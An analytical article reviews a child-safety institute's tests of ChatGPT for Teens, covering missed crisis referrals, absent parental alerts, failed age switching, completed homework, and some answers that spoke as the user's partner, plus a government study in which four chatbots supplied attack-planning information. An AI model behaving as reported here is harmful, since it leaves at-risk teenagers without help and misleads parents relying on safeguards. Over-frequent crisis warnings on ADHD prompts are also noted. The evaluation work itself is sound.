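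The largest set of scenarios, with 390 prompts, covered mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor, so that they could not adjust the standard to suit ChatGPT's answers. Testers recorded whether each answer named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. A panel of four experts, including practising psychiatrists and a pediatrician, separately judged the quality of the answers.

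The institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed. The omission hardly matters when raters judge whether an answer names a hotline, but it matters more when they judge whether the answer sounds too much like a friend.

### What OpenAI promised and what testers got

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections, on by default. The company had also begun publishing tests of how its models answer under-18s on subjects such as self-harm. Those tests can't show whether an alert reaches a parent or whether the app puts a 13-year-old in teen mode.

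| OpenAI's announcement | The institute's findings after the launch |
|---|---|
| Alerts to linked parents in "limited high-risk situations", now including eating disorders | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts; two from accounts with a longer history |
| Safeguards in areas such as self-harm and eating disorders | Generally no harmful instructions, but no crisis resource in 26% of the answers that called for one |
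| No romantic language or implied feelings | Refused romantic and sexual roleplay, but talked about its own likes and sometimes answered as if it were the user's partner |
| Homework reminders that steer teenagers to Study Mode, which tutors instead of giving answers | Reminders in 91% of trials with Study Mode off, after which ChatGPT did the homework every time |
| Reminders to take breaks | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts |
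| Teen mode for users whom the system estimates to be under 18 | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched, even after users said they were 13 |

Some protections worked well. In conversations about eating disorders, ChatGPT refused to suggest a minimum calorie intake, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a pediatrician. The hotlines it named were current. It also advised teenagers to go to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person.

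The age test is a little harder to interpret because seven days and roughly 1,000 prompts may not have been enough for OpenAI's system, which also considers how and when people use an account. OpenAI responded that stating an age in conversation is not enough to switch the account, according to Mesazhi's Albanian-language news report *ChatGPT po paraqet rrezik të madh për fëmijët*. A parent might still expect the account to switch, especially since ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13.

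### What changed between July and September

The institute published figures from both periods for the 201 crisis prompts, which it ran on accounts registered to 13-year-olds with linked parents:

| ChatGPT's answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
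| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The report's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. It missed almost as many before the launch, about 46 of 201 in the summer compared with 52 afterwards. The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives a $z$ of 0.7 for this difference, which could easily be due to chance. For the drop in hotlines, $z$ is 2.2, just above the significance threshold of 1.96, though a paired test would be more sensitive and prompts about the same condition aren't fully independent.

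The averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. On depression, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share naming any resource stayed at 88%. The institute requires 95%, so ChatGPT failed that standard in both periods.

Recommending hotlines less often may not always be worse. A teenager with a low mood and no thoughts of suicide may be better off talking to a parent, and the new answers recommended a trusted adult more often. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that didn't need one, and a user who sees too many of these may stop reading them. But these reasons make a weak case for recommending fewer hotlines in answers about suicide and self-harm.

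Teen mode may not have caused any of these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and that its test can't separate the effects of such a change from those of teen mode. ChatGPT interrupted one test conversation about psychosis to ask which of two answers the user preferred from "a new version of ChatGPT", which is direct evidence that OpenAI was experimenting. Answers after the launch were also about half as long, which left less room to mention a hotline, and a general update could have shortened them for adults too.

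Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped show whether teen mode caused the ten-point drop in the share of answers with a hotline. Teen mode would be the likely cause if the share hadn't changed for adults, but probably not if it had also dropped by ten points for them.

The comparison is more useful for judging what teen mode failed to improve. The testers ran 168 prompts in both periods about friendship, feelings and growing up. Most of the answers were functionally identical, some nearly word for word. These answers hardly improved even though OpenAI had announced stricter rules on implied feelings and may have made other changes in those weeks.

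The overall rating is a poor measure of change. In autumn 2025, before it set up the institute, Common Sense Media had already rated ChatGPT "high risk" in general and "unacceptable" for mental-health support. The institute has since expanded the tests. Its scoring table counts a severe harm as unacceptable at every level of likelihood except "unlikely", so a product could improve a great deal and keep the same rating.

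### Why old and new accounts gave different results

The testers set up more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They then had conversations of up to an hour that were explicit about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these conversations triggered an alert to a parent account. The study's only four alerts came from accounts on which testers had already run many sensitive prompts. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two arrived after the launch, within an hour of testing on those subjects.

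The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a message is. This is possible, but the old and new accounts differed in other ways. The post-launch alerts that the institute reproduces came from a paid account, whereas the new accounts were free. One of those alerts came on August 28, three days into the second test period. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's description of accounts with weeks of testing behind them, unless the account was already in use.

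OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft, saying that alerts work only after parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked that long and others had not. The rule might also explain why one of the earlier alerts took three hours, if the testers had only just linked the accounts. Alerts about eating disorders did not start until September 10, so any earlier conversation on that subject could not have triggered one.

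The accounts that produced no alert are weaker evidence if OpenAI's rule excludes many of them. If only four had been linked for long enough, the true chance of an alert could be as high as 53%. If twelve had, the upper limit would be 22%. Even these upper limits are poor for a feature that parents may rely on in an emergency, but both assume that the conversations were serious enough to deserve an alert and that OpenAI's staff had time to review them.

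Account history complicates testing of any product that adapts to its users. New accounts are easy to compare because they all start the same, but ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations by default, and few real users first use it during a crisis. Older accounts are more realistic, but testing changes them. By the 400th prompt, a tester may have described symptoms of a dozen conditions on one account, which hardly any real teenager does. Those earlier prompts may affect both the alerts and the answers. The before-and-after figures have the same problem, since the testers ran 990 prompts on one 13-year-old's account before the launch and 450 on a different one after it.

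The institute warns that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months only for homework may be no better protected in a first crisis than someone with a new account. The study included no homework-only accounts, though the worry is reasonable. A better test would compare new accounts with accounts that have a month of either homework questions or distressed conversations, all on the same subscription and linked for at least a day. If alerts reached 10% of parents in one group and 60% in another, about 15 accounts per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The main drawback would be the month of preparation, during which OpenAI might change the product again.

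### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate". It also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The institute replied that before testing, it had confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched (Yeni Şafak, *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*).

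OpenAI's objection is a good one for some of the new accounts, but it concerns only the alerts and doesn't explain the missing hotlines, the completed homework or the friend-like language. OpenAI also disputes, in general terms, whether the tests reflect expert views on how AI can support teenagers. In a statement published on November 5 in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it was still saying that the testing "may have" come too early.

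The three-hour wait is a useful finding because a parent who links the accounts could assume that alerts work immediately. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations, yet it added the wait to its help pages only after the institute's test. That addition is the clearest corrective action the report produced, although it did not fix the delay.

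At the end of October, OpenAI announced further protections for minors, including age estimates based on more signals. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*, an Italian news report, presents them as a response to legal complaints and to the institute's criticism. At least one of the protections was older, since Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, had reported in July that parents would be told about bans for violent content. The new age estimates could be a response to the institute's report, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested them. Mesazhi reports that OpenAI asked the institute to repeat its test, but no repeat seems to have followed.

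### Partners, funders and critics

OpenAI and Common Sense Media have worked together since January 2024, when they began a partnership on AI guidelines and education (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024). In January 2026 they merged two competing California ballot proposals on children's AI safety into one (Common Sense Media, 2026). When Common Sense Media launched the institute in May, it named the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, among the funders (Common Sense Media, 2026).

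The institute says that funders have no influence on its results, and that OpenAI could correct facts in the draft but not change the findings. The harsh rating suggests that OpenAI's money did not soften the review. But money from a competitor could bias the institute against OpenAI, and Common Sense Media also campaigns for laws that alarming results help to justify. It sponsored Adam's Law, a California statute named after a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI endorsed the law, which takes effect in July 2027. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the institute reported that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements: crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks.

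OpenAI has an interest in parents' trust, and it holds the records that could settle much of the dispute. It could publish how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how often its reviewers reject them. An outsider with a few dozen accounts can only estimate these numbers.

### Results that arrive after the product has changed

The institute published quickly, nine days after its last test. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney, its head of assessments, acknowledges that a full assessment can take weeks and that the product may have changed by the time the results appear.

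Government reports can take much longer. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and found that all four supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. It published the results on November 18. Google replied that the tests had used earlier models, and Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said they had added protections since the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

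OpenAI also repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. This is more informative than a general assurance, but OpenAI ran the test itself and the Accountability Office did not verify it. Other outsiders can't repeat the test because the office withheld the prompts for safety reasons.

The Accountability Office could have avoided part of this problem by repeating a sample of its requests shortly before publication. Quickly repeating the ChatGPT for Teens test would be harder because the testers would need accounts with a suitable history. They could keep their old accounts open and use them between tests, provided OpenAI didn't close them.
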